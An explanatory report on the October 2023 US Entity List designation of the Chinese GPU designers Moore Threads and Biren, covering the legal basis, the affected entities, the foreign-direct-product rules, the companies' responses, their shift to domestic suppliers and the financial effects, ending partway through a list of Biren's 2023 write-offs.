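# Moore Threads and Biren: their responses to the October 2023 US Entity List designations

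## What the October 2023 listing did and whom it named

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Department of Commerce, added two Chinese chip designers, Moore Threads and Biren Technology, and their subsidiaries to its Entity List. Anyone supplying certain goods, software or technology to the foreign organisations on this list needs a US licence. Both companies design graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens and now also use them to train and run AI systems. BIS tightened its general limits on advanced chips for China on the same day as the listing, to which both companies immediately objected.

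### The two companies

Zhang Jianzhong founded Moore Threads in Beijing in 2020 after serving as general manager of Nvidia's China business, according to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025). The prospectus for its Shanghai share offering, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), puts what the company calls a "full-function" GPU at the centre of its business and includes AI and scientific computing among the uses. A broker's report, *摩尔线程、沐曦股份 IPO 首发成功* (2025), divides its products into AI computing, professional graphics, desktop GPUs and systems-on-chip, which combine most parts of a computer on one chip. In 2023, before the October listing, the company announced mass production of two GPUs, Sudi and Chunxiao. By then, four funding rounds in two years had raised its estimated valuation above 20 billion yuan, according to The Korea Times's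 *US sanctions on Biren and Moore Threads strike strong blow*. Its shares began trading in Shanghai on 5 December 2025.

Zhang Wen, a Harvard Law School graduate who had worked on Wall Street, founded Biren in Shanghai in September 2019, a year before Moore Threads. The company raised 4.7 billion yuan within 18 months. It makes general-purpose GPUs, used mainly for AI. In August 2022 it presented its BR100 chip, which it claimed could match Nvidia's H100, according to The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*. The products in its prospectus, Biren Technology's *全球發售* (2025), are boards, servers and server clusters built around other chips, namely the BR106, the BR110 and the BR166, which joins two BR106 dies in one package. Biren first earned revenue from these products in 2023, the year it was added to the Entity List. In January 2026 it became the first mainland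 GPU maker to list in Hong Kong, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Chipmaker Biren Skyrockets in Hong Kong Trading Debut* (2026).

Both companies are fabless, meaning they design chips and pay outside factories, called foundries, to make them. At Biren, 83% of the staff worked in research and development in mid-2025, and contract manufacturers were among its main suppliers. Fabless companies usually also depend on outside suppliers for electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to draw up and check designs. Both chip manufacturing and EDA software rely on US technology.

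### The legal standard and the stated ground

*Entity List Additions* (2023), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), takes up four pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. BIS may list an organisation when it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has taken part, is taking part, or poses a significant risk of taking part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Because a significant risk is enough, BIS does not have to show that a company broke a law or that its work has already caused harm.

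The End-User Review Committee adds names to the Entity List by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. BIS did not have to warn the companies, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these rules from the usual requirements to publish a proposal, take public comments and delay the effective date. The listing took effect on 17 October, two days before the Federal Register published it. In June 2026 the trade-policy database Global Trade Alert still showed it in force, with no revocation date.

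BIS gave the same reason for listing all thirteen entities. It wrote that they "are involved in the development of advanced computing integrated circuits". Such chips "can be used to provide artificial intelligence capabilities", which can further the development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance applications "that create national security concerns". BIS concluded that this activity is contrary to US national security and foreign policy interests.

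BIS objected to the two companies' chip design work because of what some buyer might do with the type of chip they develop. It named no weapon, military customer or sale, and it did not allege that either company had broken any law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of the same day, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), gives no further specifics. In it, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of China's "military-civil fusion strategy", the policy of drawing civilian industry into military work, but she was describing the whole package of rules that BIS issued that day.

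The standard requires specific facts, and BIS published none about Moore Threads or Biren. The committee may have had some, but outsiders can't tell from these two documents, so the US case is hard to confirm or refute.

### The thirteen names

BIS described the thirteen as "two PRC entities and their subsidiaries" but did not say which subsidiary belongs to which company. Most can be matched to a parent by name. Biren's can also be checked against its prospectus from two years later, which names its entities on the Entity List.

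| Name in the US rule | Group | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Moore Thread Intelligent Technology (Beijing) | Moore Threads | Parent company |
| Moore Thread Intelligent Technology (Chengdu) | Moore Threads | |
| Moore Thread Intelligent Technology (Shanghai) | Moore Threads | |
| Shanghai Biren Intelligent Technology | Biren | Parent company, now Shanghai Biren Technology |
| Beijing Biren Technology Development | Biren | Same name in the prospectus |
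| Hangzhou Biren Technology Development | Biren | Same name in the prospectus |
| Shanghai Biren Information Technology | Biren | Same name in the prospectus |
| Zhuhai Biren Integrated Circuit | Biren | Same name in the prospectus |
| Suzhou Xinyan Holdings | Biren | Now Shanghai Xinzhili Enterprise Development |
| Guangzhou Biren Integrated Circuit | Biren | No exact match in the prospectus |
| Shanghai Biren Integrated Circuit | Biren | No exact match in the prospectus |
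| Light Cloud (Hangzhou) Technology | Not stated | Absent from Biren's count |
| Superburning Semiconductor (Nanjing) | Not stated | Absent from Biren's count |

BIS dropped the final "s" from Moore Threads in all three entries, but the Beijing company is clearly the Moore Threads parent, because one of the eight addresses BIS gave for it is the registered address on the cover of the Moore Threads prospectus. BIS listed Biren's parent under its original name and added "Shanghai Biren Technology" as an alias on 11 April 2024.

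Biren also counts eight listed entities, but its list differs slightly from the one in the US rule. The US rule lists a Guangzhou company and a Shanghai company, both called "Integrated Circuit", while Biren lists two Guangzhou companies, called Intelligent Technology and Semiconductor Technology. The companies were probably renamed, as Suzhou Xinyan was, but Biren's account of the listing gives a former name only for Suzhou Xinyan.

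That leaves Light Cloud and Superburning. Both are Moore Threads companies if BIS was right that all thirteen belong to two groups and if Biren's count is complete. This inference is reasonable but unproven, because Biren drew up its count in December 2025 and might have left out a subsidiary it had sold or closed since 2023. Neither company shares an address with any other company named in the rule, so the addresses don't show which group they belong to.

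The exact names mattered because the listing applied only to the legal entities it named. Biren's US lawyers, Jacobson Burton Kelley, concluded that until 29 September 2025 the restrictions did not cover legally separate group companies that were not on the list. On that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's affiliates rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities. After trade talks with China, the White House suspended the rule for one year from 10 November 2025.

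### What a supplier has to do

A supplier must get a licence when a listed company is the purchaser, the end user, or an intermediate or final consignee in a transaction. The requirement covers every item "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, which are the US rules on which goods, software and technology need an export licence. This includes many items that can go to an ordinary Chinese buyer without a licence. BIS also restricts most of the standing licence exceptions for listed companies.

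Biren told its investors that the licence requirement applies even if the listed company is only buying on someone else's behalf. It also said the requirement is not retroactive. A listed company may keep using what it acquired before 17 October 2023, but it needs a licence to get more of the same item or a newer version. For software with regular releases, the restriction on newer versions presumably becomes a bigger problem each year.

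A supplier can apply for a licence, but BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses them unless the applicant gives it a reason to approve. The policy falls short of a ban because BIS can still grant a licence.

The restrictions described so far would leave a foreign foundry largely unaffected, because US rules do not automatically cover chips made abroad. But each of the thirteen entries also carries a footnote 4 designation, which widens "items subject to the EAR" to include certain items made outside the United States with US technology or software. As a result, BIS said in its press release, foundries making chips for the listed companies need a licence to send the chips to them or to anyone acting for them.

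The grace period covered only goods already aboard a carrier on 17 October 2023 under actual orders, which could continue to their destination under the old terms before 16 November. However, the same clause requires a licence for any such goods not exported before midnight on 17 October. The law firm Thompson Hine repeated both dates in its summary without comment. The dates are consistent if goods that had left by midnight had until mid-November to arrive. Chips take months to produce, and on any reading, orders still in production got no relief.

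### A worked example

Suppose a listed company orders 500 wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, from a foundry outside the United States that uses machines built with US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* applies to the order only if it meets one condition about the product and one about the customer.

The wafers can meet the product condition in two ways. They may be the direct product of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and carries one of the control codes in the rule. Or they may come from a plant where any essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself the direct product of US technology or software under those codes, wherever the equipment was built. One such machine is enough for the foundry in the example to meet the condition. BIS has lengthened the list of codes from eighteen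 in the November 2024 text to twenty-six in a summary table from December 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)*, 2024).

The customer condition is met if the foundry knows that a company with a footnote 4 designation is a party to the transaction, and here the listed company is the purchaser. The condition would still be met if the company ordered through an unlisted trading firm and the foundry knew that the wafers would go into a part or piece of equipment that the listed company makes, buys or orders.

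With both conditions met, the wafers are subject to the EAR. The Entity List entry then requires a licence for them, and BIS reviews the application under the presumption of denial. The order would fall outside the rule only if no essential machine and no relevant software traced back to the listed US technology, or if the foundry did not know whom it was supplying. A foundry inside China gets no exemption because the rule covers any plant outside the United States, though it is harder to enforce against a Chinese factory.

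The chip's computing power did not matter in the example, because the foreign-made product can be any item for a footnote 4 company.

### The chip-performance rules of the same day

BIS issued three rules on 17 October 2023, which press accounts often treat as one. According to a summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2023), one covered advanced chips, one covered chipmaking equipment, and one added entities to the Entity List.

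The advanced-chip rule limits which chips anyone may sell to any buyer in China. It restricts chips that exceed either the performance threshold BIS set in October 2022 or a new threshold for "performance density", which BIS added to prevent workarounds such as buying many smaller chips instead of a few large ones. Selling chips just below the limits requires notifying the US government. BIS opened this rule to public comment for 60 days and delayed its effective date by about a month, but did neither for the listing.

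Entity List requirements are independent of the others in the EAR and apply on top of them, according to Thompson Hine. If the 500 wafers carry a chip above the performance thresholds, the foundry needs a licence on two separate grounds. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, had already suspended work for Biren in 2022, a year before the listing, to comply with US rules. If the chip falls below the thresholds, the foundry needs a licence only because of the listing. The advanced-chip rule included an exemption for chips in consumer products, but the listing has none, so it covers foundry orders for Moore Threads' desktop graphics chips as fully as orders for its AI chips.

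## What the two companies said, and how it answers the US case

### The October 2023 statements

Moore Threads and Biren each answered the listing with an open letter. Gao's 18 October article for JW Insights, a Chinese trade news service, gave the fullest English version of both.

Moore Threads made a "strong protest" and wrote that it had "strictly complied with the laws and regulations of relevant countries and regions" since its founding. It also pointed to its "sound export control compliance management system" and accompanying working guidelines. The company added that it was talking to all parties and assessing the effects, according to Ma and Zhu's *Chinese chip companies strongly object to new US export control measures* (2023).

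Biren wrote that it "strongly opposes" the decision and that it obeys the law in every country and region where it operates. It too was assessing the effects and planned to consult various parties. Unlike Moore Threads, it promised to appeal, but reports of the promise differ. Gao reports that Biren would "actively seek appeal", which sounds like a formal challenge. Ma and Zhu report that it would appeal to the relevant US government departments and call on Washington to re-examine the decision. 羅, writing in Chinese for the financial news site Anue, mentions only the call for a re-examination. Biren may have meant a legal filing, a public plea or both.

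In these accounts, Moore Threads did not say it would appeal, and Biren did not mention a compliance system. Neither company denied designing advanced AI chips. Neither said whether it had military customers or how it would keep its chips from reaching them, although the US case rests on how militaries could use such chips. Both companies wrote their statements within about a day of the listing, which may explain some of the omissions.

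Gao wrongly counts a third chip designer, Cambricon, among the thirteen listed entities. The Bureau of Industry and Security named no Cambricon company in the rule. Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper only that it was still studying the new restrictions.

The Chinese government objected separately and on broader grounds. On 18 October a Commerce Ministry spokesperson accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and "unilateral bullying", according to Xinhua's *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023). The ministry wanted Washington to lift all its chip controls on China. It based its objection on market rules and global supply chains, and the quoted remarks contain no defence of either company's conduct.

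### Zhang Jianzhong's letter to staff

On 6 November 2023 Zhang Jianzhong, founder and chief executive of Moore Threads, wrote to employees to announce job cuts, which he blamed on the US sanctions. According to TechNode's *Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads cuts staff due to US sanctions* (2023), Zhang wrote that the new limits had severely affected the whole Chinese GPU and AI chip industry. He set out a three-year plan to speed up the company's own research, refine its products, get more customers using them and build efficient teams, and announced two new divisions, one for AI strategy and one for "metaverse computing".

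The letter was also meant to raise morale. "There are no darkest hours for Chinese GPU makers, only boundless possibilities," Zhang wrote, in TechNode's translation. He reminded staff that the company had completed three GPUs in three years on MUSA, its own chip architecture, and promised that "nothing will affect our determination to continue" (Li, 2023). He also said the company had received a lot of support from the government, investors and partners in the preceding weeks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese GPU start-up Moore Threads to cut jobs after US sanctions*. Bloomberg News reviewed the letter, according to its story, which Air Freight News carried as *China AI chipmaker Moore Threads cuts jobs after US blacklisting*.

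In October, Moore Threads argued that it did not deserve the listing. Three weeks later, in the passages the press quoted, Zhang did not repeat that argument or mention any attempt to get the company off the list. A reorganisation and a three-year plan suggest that he expected the restrictions to last.

### Testing the compliance claim

Moore Threads said that it had obeyed the law and had a system for doing so. According to an undated policy statement on its website, all employees, including executives, must follow export-control guidelines and operating procedures. The company reviews transactions according to their risk, hires outside specialists to train staff, and writes compliance terms into its contracts with business partners. Employees who break the rules face discipline.

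This is the company's own description, with no outside audit and no count of the deals the reviews stopped. Moore Threads may also have written it after the listing.

In a 2025 legal opinion for the Moore Threads share offering, the Beijing law firm Jingtian & Gongcheng found that the company and its Chinese subsidiaries had received no major penalties in several fields, including customs and foreign exchange. It did find that a Hangzhou branch had paid two tax fines of 50 yuan each, and that a foreign subsidiary had paid a fine of about 6,122 yuan over its income tax.

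However, the firm gave an opinion only on Chinese law and said it was not qualified to judge foreign law. Its findings therefore can't confirm that Moore Threads obeyed US export rules, which is the part of the claim that matters most to the US government. The US rule doesn't contradict the claim either, since BIS accused neither company of a violation.

Even if Moore Threads' compliance claim is entirely true, it does not rebut the published US ground, which is that the companies develop advanced chips. A lawful activity can still be contrary to US security interests, and BIS did not suggest that designing a GPU in Beijing or Shanghai is illegal. Moore Threads' compliance records would have been the natural defence if BIS had accused it of buying restricted goods through a front company, but they have little bearing on the ground BIS gave. Biren's shorter assurance that it obeys the law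 has little bearing on it either.

A more relevant answer would have dealt with the chips or their buyers, for example by arguing that the chips are too weak to count as "advanced computing" chips or by showing that the company refuses military customers. Moore Threads' transaction reviews come closest to this. But the policy commits the company to following export-control and sanctions law, and a Chinese company that sells a chip to a military buyer in China may not be breaking any such law.

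### The case for the companies and the US reply

The companies would have had a better argument if they had pointed out that BIS published no evidence about either of them, and that its stated reason, read literally, would apply to any designer of such chips, including Nvidia. The difference is that Moore Threads and Biren are in China, where the US believes the state draws civilian technology into military work. That is mainly an argument about China, and a company can do little to answer it through its own conduct.

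BIS was also imprecise about ownership and did not say whose subsidiaries Light Cloud (Hangzhou) and Superburning Semiconductor (Nanjing) were. The 2025 Moore Threads prospectus lists two companies in the same cities whose Chinese names translate as Light Cloud and Superburning, so both are connected to Moore Threads. By 2025 they were investments rather than subsidiaries, since the prospectus classes them as companies in which Moore Threads holds a stake, separately from its wholly owned subsidiaries. The ownership may have been different in October 2023.

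The US replies that the chips are dangerous because of what they can do, whatever their designers intend. In the rules it published on the day of the listing, BIS argued that AI running on advanced chips and supercomputers can improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions, planning and logistics, as 羅 reported. GPUs are general-purpose, so a board that trains a shopping assistant can also train software to pick out ships in satellite images, and the designer may never learn which use a buyer has in mind. On this view, a company's clean legal record offers little reassurance about its future buyers.

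There is evidence that the Chinese military buys commercial AI chips. In a June 2022 study that 羅 cites, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined Chinese military tenders from eight months of 2020. It identified 97 AI chips, nearly all of them designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi. The study supports the general US concern but contains no evidence against Moore Threads or Biren, neither of which had a product on the market in 2020.

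A US official could answer that if China's military loses access to American chips, it will look for Chinese ones, and that both companies are obvious candidates to supply them. Moore Threads presents itself as part of a national effort. In 2023 it made self-sufficiency in chips its top priority, according to the South China Morning Post. In the prospectus, Zhang told investors that the company would work to solve GPU problems in areas important to national strategy. These statements show support for China's industrial policy, but they do not show sales to its armed forces. The US case against the two companies is therefore a prediction, though the legal standard for a listing requires only a prediction.

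### Biren's appeal and the removal procedure

A listed company can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to remove it from the Entity List. Under section 744.16 of the Export Administration Regulations, the company sends a written request with its reasons to the chair of the End-User Review Committee. In its guidance, BIS calls such a request an "appeal", the word Biren used in the English versions of its statement.

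The procedure runs as follows:

1. The company submits its request in English and explains why BIS should remove or change its entry.
2. BIS reviews the request internally and passes it to the committee, which normally has 30 days to vote.
3. A BIS official, the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, sends the company the decision in writing.
4. If the committee has approved the removal, BIS publishes it in the Federal Register. Until then, suppliers still need a licence.

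The Commerce Department estimated that a request for removal from the Entity List takes about 15 hours to prepare, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* (2026). The department expected about 20 requests, including those for the separate Unverified List.

The vote is a much bigger obstacle, because the committee must be unanimous to remove a company. A single objection, from the Defense Department for example, is enough to block a request. Under the committee's rules, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency that disagrees with the result can take the matter to a higher committee, then to a review board and finally to the president. The higher committee and the review board do not have to be unanimous. However, only a government agency can escalate a case this way, and the company cannot use BIS's ordinary appeals process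 against the final decision. If its request were blocked, Biren would therefore need at least one agency willing to escalate its case.

Some requests for removal succeed. In one rule, for instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed a person from the list because the committee had approved that person's request. Biren would have a harder case than some companies, because BIS listed it for its main business, which it is still in. A company listed over a particular deal or customer could point to changes it had made since.

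When BIS paused the affiliates rule for a year, it also suspended the opening text of the paragraph on removal requests in section 744.16, which that rule had amended. Listed companies could probably still apply for removal, because the committee's own rules also give them that right. The Commerce Department was also still planning for new requests in May 2026.

It is unclear whether Biren ever filed a request. The reports from October 2023 mention only its intention to do so, and Moore Threads announced no such intention. BIS commits to publishing removals and changes to the list, but its guidance contains no such commitment for requests or refusals, so Biren could have applied and been refused without any public record.

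If either company did apply, there is no sign that it succeeded. Biren still described the listing as in force in its December 2025 prospectus, and the Global Trade Alert entry from June 2026 is the latest firm evidence that it was still in force.

### What the companies later told investors

Two years after its protest, Moore Threads described its Entity List designation in a much flatter tone. Its prospectus, signed on 28 November 2025, places the designation third among the main risks, after the company's losses and the possibility of the exchange delisting its shares. The company ranked these risks by importance or likely effect on an investor's decision.

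In a one-paragraph passage on the listing, Moore Threads wrote that its designation places certain limits on buying materials produced in the United States, and on buying or using intellectual property and development tools that contain US technology. The company said it had changed its supply strategy in response, and that its revenue could fall sharply in an extreme case if the United States or other countries tightened their restrictions further. It did not protest the listing in that paragraph, defend its compliance record or mention a request for removal.

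Biren took a similarly practical approach, explaining the scope of the restrictions to investors in its prospectus. It also presented US trade restrictions as a continuing risk to its finances and path to profit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO*.

A risk section exists to warn investors, and a company that plays down a known danger there can face legal claims, so the change of tone does not mean that either company had come to accept the US decision. Moore Threads' compliance claim did become narrower, though. In October 2023 the company said it complied with the laws of all "relevant countries and regions", but its lawyers' opinion in the 2025 offering covered only Chinese law.

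## How the listing affected chip manufacturing and supplies

### Biren's loss of TSMC in 2022

Biren had already lost access to TSMC a year before the listing. It had designed its BR100 chip for a 7-nanometre process. Chipmakers name each generation of process in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means more transistors fit in the same area. On 7 October 2022 BIS tightened its controls on advanced chips for China. According to The Korea Times, Bloomberg reported that month that TSMC had suspended work for Biren to comply with US rules.

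The 2023 listing made it harder for Biren to regain access to TSMC, which it had already lost in an earlier suspension. The 2022 limits applied to chips above a certain performance, so a designer could in principle return to TSMC with a weaker chip. After the listing, even a weak chip needed a licence. The Standard gives the listing as the reason Biren cannot use TSMC, without mentioning the earlier suspension. The loss of TSMC may be one reason Biren's later products use chips other than the BR100.

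The Korea Times reported no such suspension at Moore Threads. The company's main wafer supplier in 2022 was still its largest supplier in 2023.

### Old stock and unlisted subsidiaries

The companies could keep using what they had obtained before the listing, but some items last longer than others. A test machine bought in 2022 may work for many years, while a stock of wafers shrinks as the company sells chips. Licences for chip designs also expire. According to its prospectus, Moore Threads spreads their cost over three to five years, based on the terms of its contracts, so a licence that began in 2022 would end between 2025 and 2027.

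In the view of Biren's US lawyers, unlisted subsidiaries offered a second, limited way to obtain controlled items until the affiliates rule of 29 September 2025. A subsidiary could buy a controlled item for itself but could not act as a front for its listed parent.

The affiliates rule closed this gap, even for companies owned indirectly or jointly by listed entities. It would cover, for example, the four wholly owned subsidiaries that Moore Threads set up between January and March 2025, after BIS had made the 2023 listings. Biren wrote that its unlisted companies were not buying controlled items and did not plan to. It expected no material effect from the rule, even after the suspension ended.

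That suspension was due to end in November 2026, and it is unclear whether the US government extended it. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026), which covers a BIS rule issued days after the suspension was due to end, does not mention the affiliates rule.

### What the companies disclosed about their purchases

Moore Threads told investors that it had responded to the listing with domestic substitutes and in-house development. The sponsor's letter from CITIC Securities for the company's offering, *发行保荐书* (2025), warns that changing suppliers may raise costs because each step of chipmaking is specialised and technically demanding.

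Biren was more optimistic. It said it had signed agreements with domestic suppliers, or developed its own alternatives, for the controlled or possibly controlled items its listed entities used to buy. It said the domestic items did not materially harm its products' performance or sales, or its research, and that domestic suppliers would help it cut costs in the long run.

Those are general assurances. Moore Threads also published figures for its purchases, which give a more detailed picture:

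| Moore Threads' purchases, million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials, mainly wafers, servers, network equipment and electronic parts | 295 | 182 | 521 | 81 |
| Process and technical services, mainly trial production | 131 | 115 | 386 | 70 |
| Outside processing, mainly packaging and testing | 73 | 22 | 54 | 6 |
| Intangible assets, mainly licensed chip designs | 126 | 163 | 36 | 62 |
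| Fixed assets, mainly simulation tools and test servers | 102 | 85 | 56 | 32 |

The figures do not separate Chinese goods from foreign ones. The company also identified most of its large suppliers only by code name, so the figures can show when a supplier lost its place but rarely which company replaced it.

### Wafers

The listing affects wafer supplies because foundries use equipment containing US technology. Moore Threads bought wafers and trial production worth 289 million yuan from "Supplier L" in 2022, a third of all its purchases, but only 131 million yuan worth in 2023. In 2024 the company spent far more on raw materials and process services, yet Supplier L was no longer among its five largest suppliers. The fifth-largest sold it 43 million yuan of goods that year, so Supplier L sold it at most that amount.

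The timing suggests that the listing caused Moore Threads to lose its main wafer supplier, but this is unproven because the company did not say where Supplier L was based or why purchases from it fell.

Moore Threads' prepayments also rose from 76 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 1.13 billion in June 2025, more than three times its total purchases in the first half of 2025. The company attributed the increase to its growth and to changed conditions that required it to order early and pay part of the price up front. Ernst & Young's Chinese firm audited the accounts containing these figures, which makes them stronger evidence than a company statement. The audit report did not name the factories that would make the chips.

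Biren has said that it now buys chip manufacturing in China, but it named no foundry in that statement.

### Packaging and memory

A packaging firm takes the finished dies cut from a wafer, adds external electrical connections and encloses them. Footnote 4 can cover this work just as it can cover a foundry's.

Moore Threads paid "Supplier F" 59 million yuan for packaging and testing in 2022. Supplier F was not among its five largest suppliers in 2023, when the company spent too little on outside processing for any packaging firm to rank that high. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that the US restrictions had an effect.

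Biren says its packaging is now domestic too. Packaging is especially important to Biren because its BR166 joins two dies in one package, so a packaging fault can waste two good dies.

GPUs also need memory chips to hold the data they are working on. A foreign-made memory chip falls under the listing if it meets the same product and customer conditions as a wafer. Moore Threads bought DRAM, the standard type of working memory, from a company identified only as "Supplier N". It spent 46 million yuan on DRAM from this supplier in 2024 and another 22 million yuan on DRAM and electronic parts in the first half of 2025. Because the supplier is not named, it is unclear whether the memory was Chinese. Biren did not mention memory separately in its general assurance about domestic replacements.

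### Design software and licensed designs

The listing applies directly to US design software, without relying on the rules on foreign-made products. Chip designers also license ready-made circuit blocks from other firms so they do not have to design every part of a chip themselves.

In 2023 Moore Threads spent 136 million yuan on simulation tools and licensed designs from two suppliers, "R1" and "T1". Neither was among its five largest suppliers in 2024 or the first half of 2025. Its total spending on intangible assets, mainly design licences, fell from 163 million yuan in 2023 to 36 million in 2024. The listing could explain these changes, but so could normal chip development, since a company may buy several years of licences when it starts a design.

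By early 2025 it was buying EDA software from another supplier, "JA", and spent 29 million yuan on it in six months. It did not disclose whether the software was Chinese.

The evidence for in-house development is clearer. In 2025 Moore Threads had a research project to develop its own circuit blocks, including a memory controller, a processor core and the network that carries data across the chip. The company says it developed all the core technology in its newest products in-house. Biren said it had replaced some items with its own work but did not specify which.

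### Servers and other components

Moore Threads sells complete computing clusters as well as chips, so it needs servers, network equipment and circuit boards. US-made parts for these machines also need a licence. In 2024 the company bought 296 million yuan of servers and network equipment from a supplier it identified only as "Company B1". It also bought 43 million yuan of baseboards, which connect several GPUs in a server, from Zhejiang Hongtai Yongcheng, one of the few large suppliers it named.

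Moore Threads' largest supplier in 2024 was "S1", a group controlled by relatives of Zhang Jianzhong's wife, which sold it 377 million yuan of raw materials, assets and services. The company did not break that sum down further. Related parties' share of its total purchases rose from 1.2% in 2022 to 36.4% in 2024, then fell to 27.5% in the first half of 2025. In its sponsor's letter, CITIC Securities warned that production could suffer if the main suppliers or related parties failed to deliver and the company could not replace them.

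### The rule of 16 November 2026

Three years after the listing, BIS tightened its controls on foundries again. The earlier version dated from January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security required foundries and packaging firms to get a licence to export certain advanced chips unless they met one of three conditions:

- A designer approved or authorised under the BIS rules attested that the chip was below the performance limit.
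- The foundry packaged the chip outside Macau and other restricted destinations and verified its transistor count.
- A packaging firm approved by BIS verified the transistor count.

BIS issued an interim final rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. According to the Economic Observer's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), the rule ended both exemptions based on transistor counts for designers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in mainland China, Macau or several other places. Until then, these designers could have a commercial chip made abroad without a licence if it had no more than 30 billion transistors.

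The change covers logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre or more advanced processes, and chips with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. It therefore affects phone and car chips as well as AI chips.

Accounts differ on when a foundry can still make a designer's chips. 魏 (2026) reported in *流片不确定性升温，国产GPU四小龙股价集体重挫* that a foundry can take an order only if the designer is on BIS's approved list. The Economic Observer described another route, in which a designer asks BIS to classify a chip in advance and can have it made as usual if BIS finds that the controls do not cover it.

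The same rule requires licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. It also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. China's Commerce Ministry objected on 17 November and threatened countermeasures.

In principle, the foundry changes should make little difference to Moore Threads and Biren. The lost exemptions applied to the general chip rules, while the Entity List has required a separate licence since 2023, regardless of transistor count. The changes mattered much more to designers that BIS had not listed. Caixin reported on 23 November that several Chinese AI chip companies had still been using Samsung and TSMC.

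The Economic Observer soon reported, citing market information, that TSMC had paused affected orders from mainland customers without a US licence, and that Samsung had told some customers it would hold back chips awaiting review. TSMC had not answered the newspaper's questions by publication. 魏 treated a related rumour, that Samsung was closely investigating its Chinese customers, as unverified.

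### The companies' replies to the new rule

Biren replied on 25 November, after its share price had fallen sharply. A representative told the 21st Century Business Herald that the company had bought no items subject to the EAR since the 2023 listing, according to Eastmoney's *壁仞科技：目前从国内供应商采购芯片制造及封装服务* (2026). The representative said Biren had replaced the items its listed entities used to buy with domestic products or its own, and now bought chip manufacturing and packaging from domestic suppliers.

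Biren's claim to have bought nothing subject to the EAR is the hardest to check, because the company did not identify its manufacturers or describe their equipment. Footnote 4 also applies to plants in China, so the claim is true only if those manufacturers use no essential machines that derive from the listed US technology, or if Biren meant something narrower, such as goods bought from abroad.

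At an investor briefing on 1 December, an investor asked Moore Threads whether it had secured foundry capacity for Huagang, its next generation of chips, and whether it had planned a domestic production line. Zhang Jianzhong replied that the company had been moving its supply chain to China since 2023 and expected to launch a Huagang GPU by the end of the year, according to the Beijing News's *英伟达风波下“国产替代”是否已提前规划？摩尔线程创始人回应* (2026).

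Zhang also cited 3.36 billion yuan of inventory and 2.6 billion yuan of prepayments at the end of September 2026 as evidence of preparation. In the reported answer, he did not name a foundry or say that the company had secured capacity.

Miao Tianyi of Puzhuo Capital, an outside investor, broadly supports both accounts. In an interview for 财经杂志's *最高跌超85%，国产GPU为何集体下跌？* (2026), Miao said that Biren's and Moore Threads' main products already relied largely on domestic wafer lines, while two Chinese rivals, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame, could still use foreign foundries. Miao's opinion is informed, but the article cites no contracts or factory records to support it.

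### What domestic manufacturing leaves unsolved

Moving production to Chinese factories makes the companies less exposed to US decisions but dependent on a small supply of advanced manufacturing capacity. An unnamed fund manager told 财经杂志 that Chinese foundries had to give their limited advanced capacity to leading designers first, so some second-tier firms went abroad.

The November rule may now send those firms back to domestic suppliers. Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame both said on 20 November that they were working with domestic suppliers, according to Yicai Global. Biren and Moore Threads could therefore face more competition for the same factories, even though the new rule has little direct effect on them. Biren may be more exposed, since 财经杂志 appears to count it among the second-tier firms.

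An analyst told 魏 that the yield of China's advanced processes, the share of chips on each wafer that work, remained uncertain. With a low yield, a designer needs more wafers to get the same number of working chips, which raises costs and uses more of the scarce capacity. Biren's assurance that domestic parts did not materially harm performance does not address yield, because a chip can perform well even if many others from the same wafer fail.

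The same analyst was unsure how suppliers would allocate high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that feed data quickly to AI chips. The brokerage CITIC Securities expected manufacturing limits to restrict the supply of Chinese AI chips in the short term. It expected growth to follow if domestic memory, manufacturing and packaging improved.

Moore Threads' large inventory and prepayments may carry it through a temporary shortage. But in its 2025 prospectus, the company warned that it might have to write off part of the prepayments if a supplier could neither deliver the goods nor refund the payment.

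## How the companies' finances and operations fared after the listing

### Biren's write-off in 2023

The listing's clearest cost was a 108.7 million yuan charge in Biren's 2023 accounts, labelled a special loss on certain assets. Biren lost 1.74 billion yuan in total that year, and the charge made up about 9% of its operating loss. Tom's Hardware wrote that the listing had "contributed to a 108.7 million yuan loss that year", which a reader could mistake for Biren's whole loss.

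In its prospectus, Biren attributed the charge directly to the listing. It had written off four kinds of asset:

- prepayments connected with suppliers that the US restrictions affected
- EDA software
- raw materials that such suppliers were holding for it
- equipment used in research

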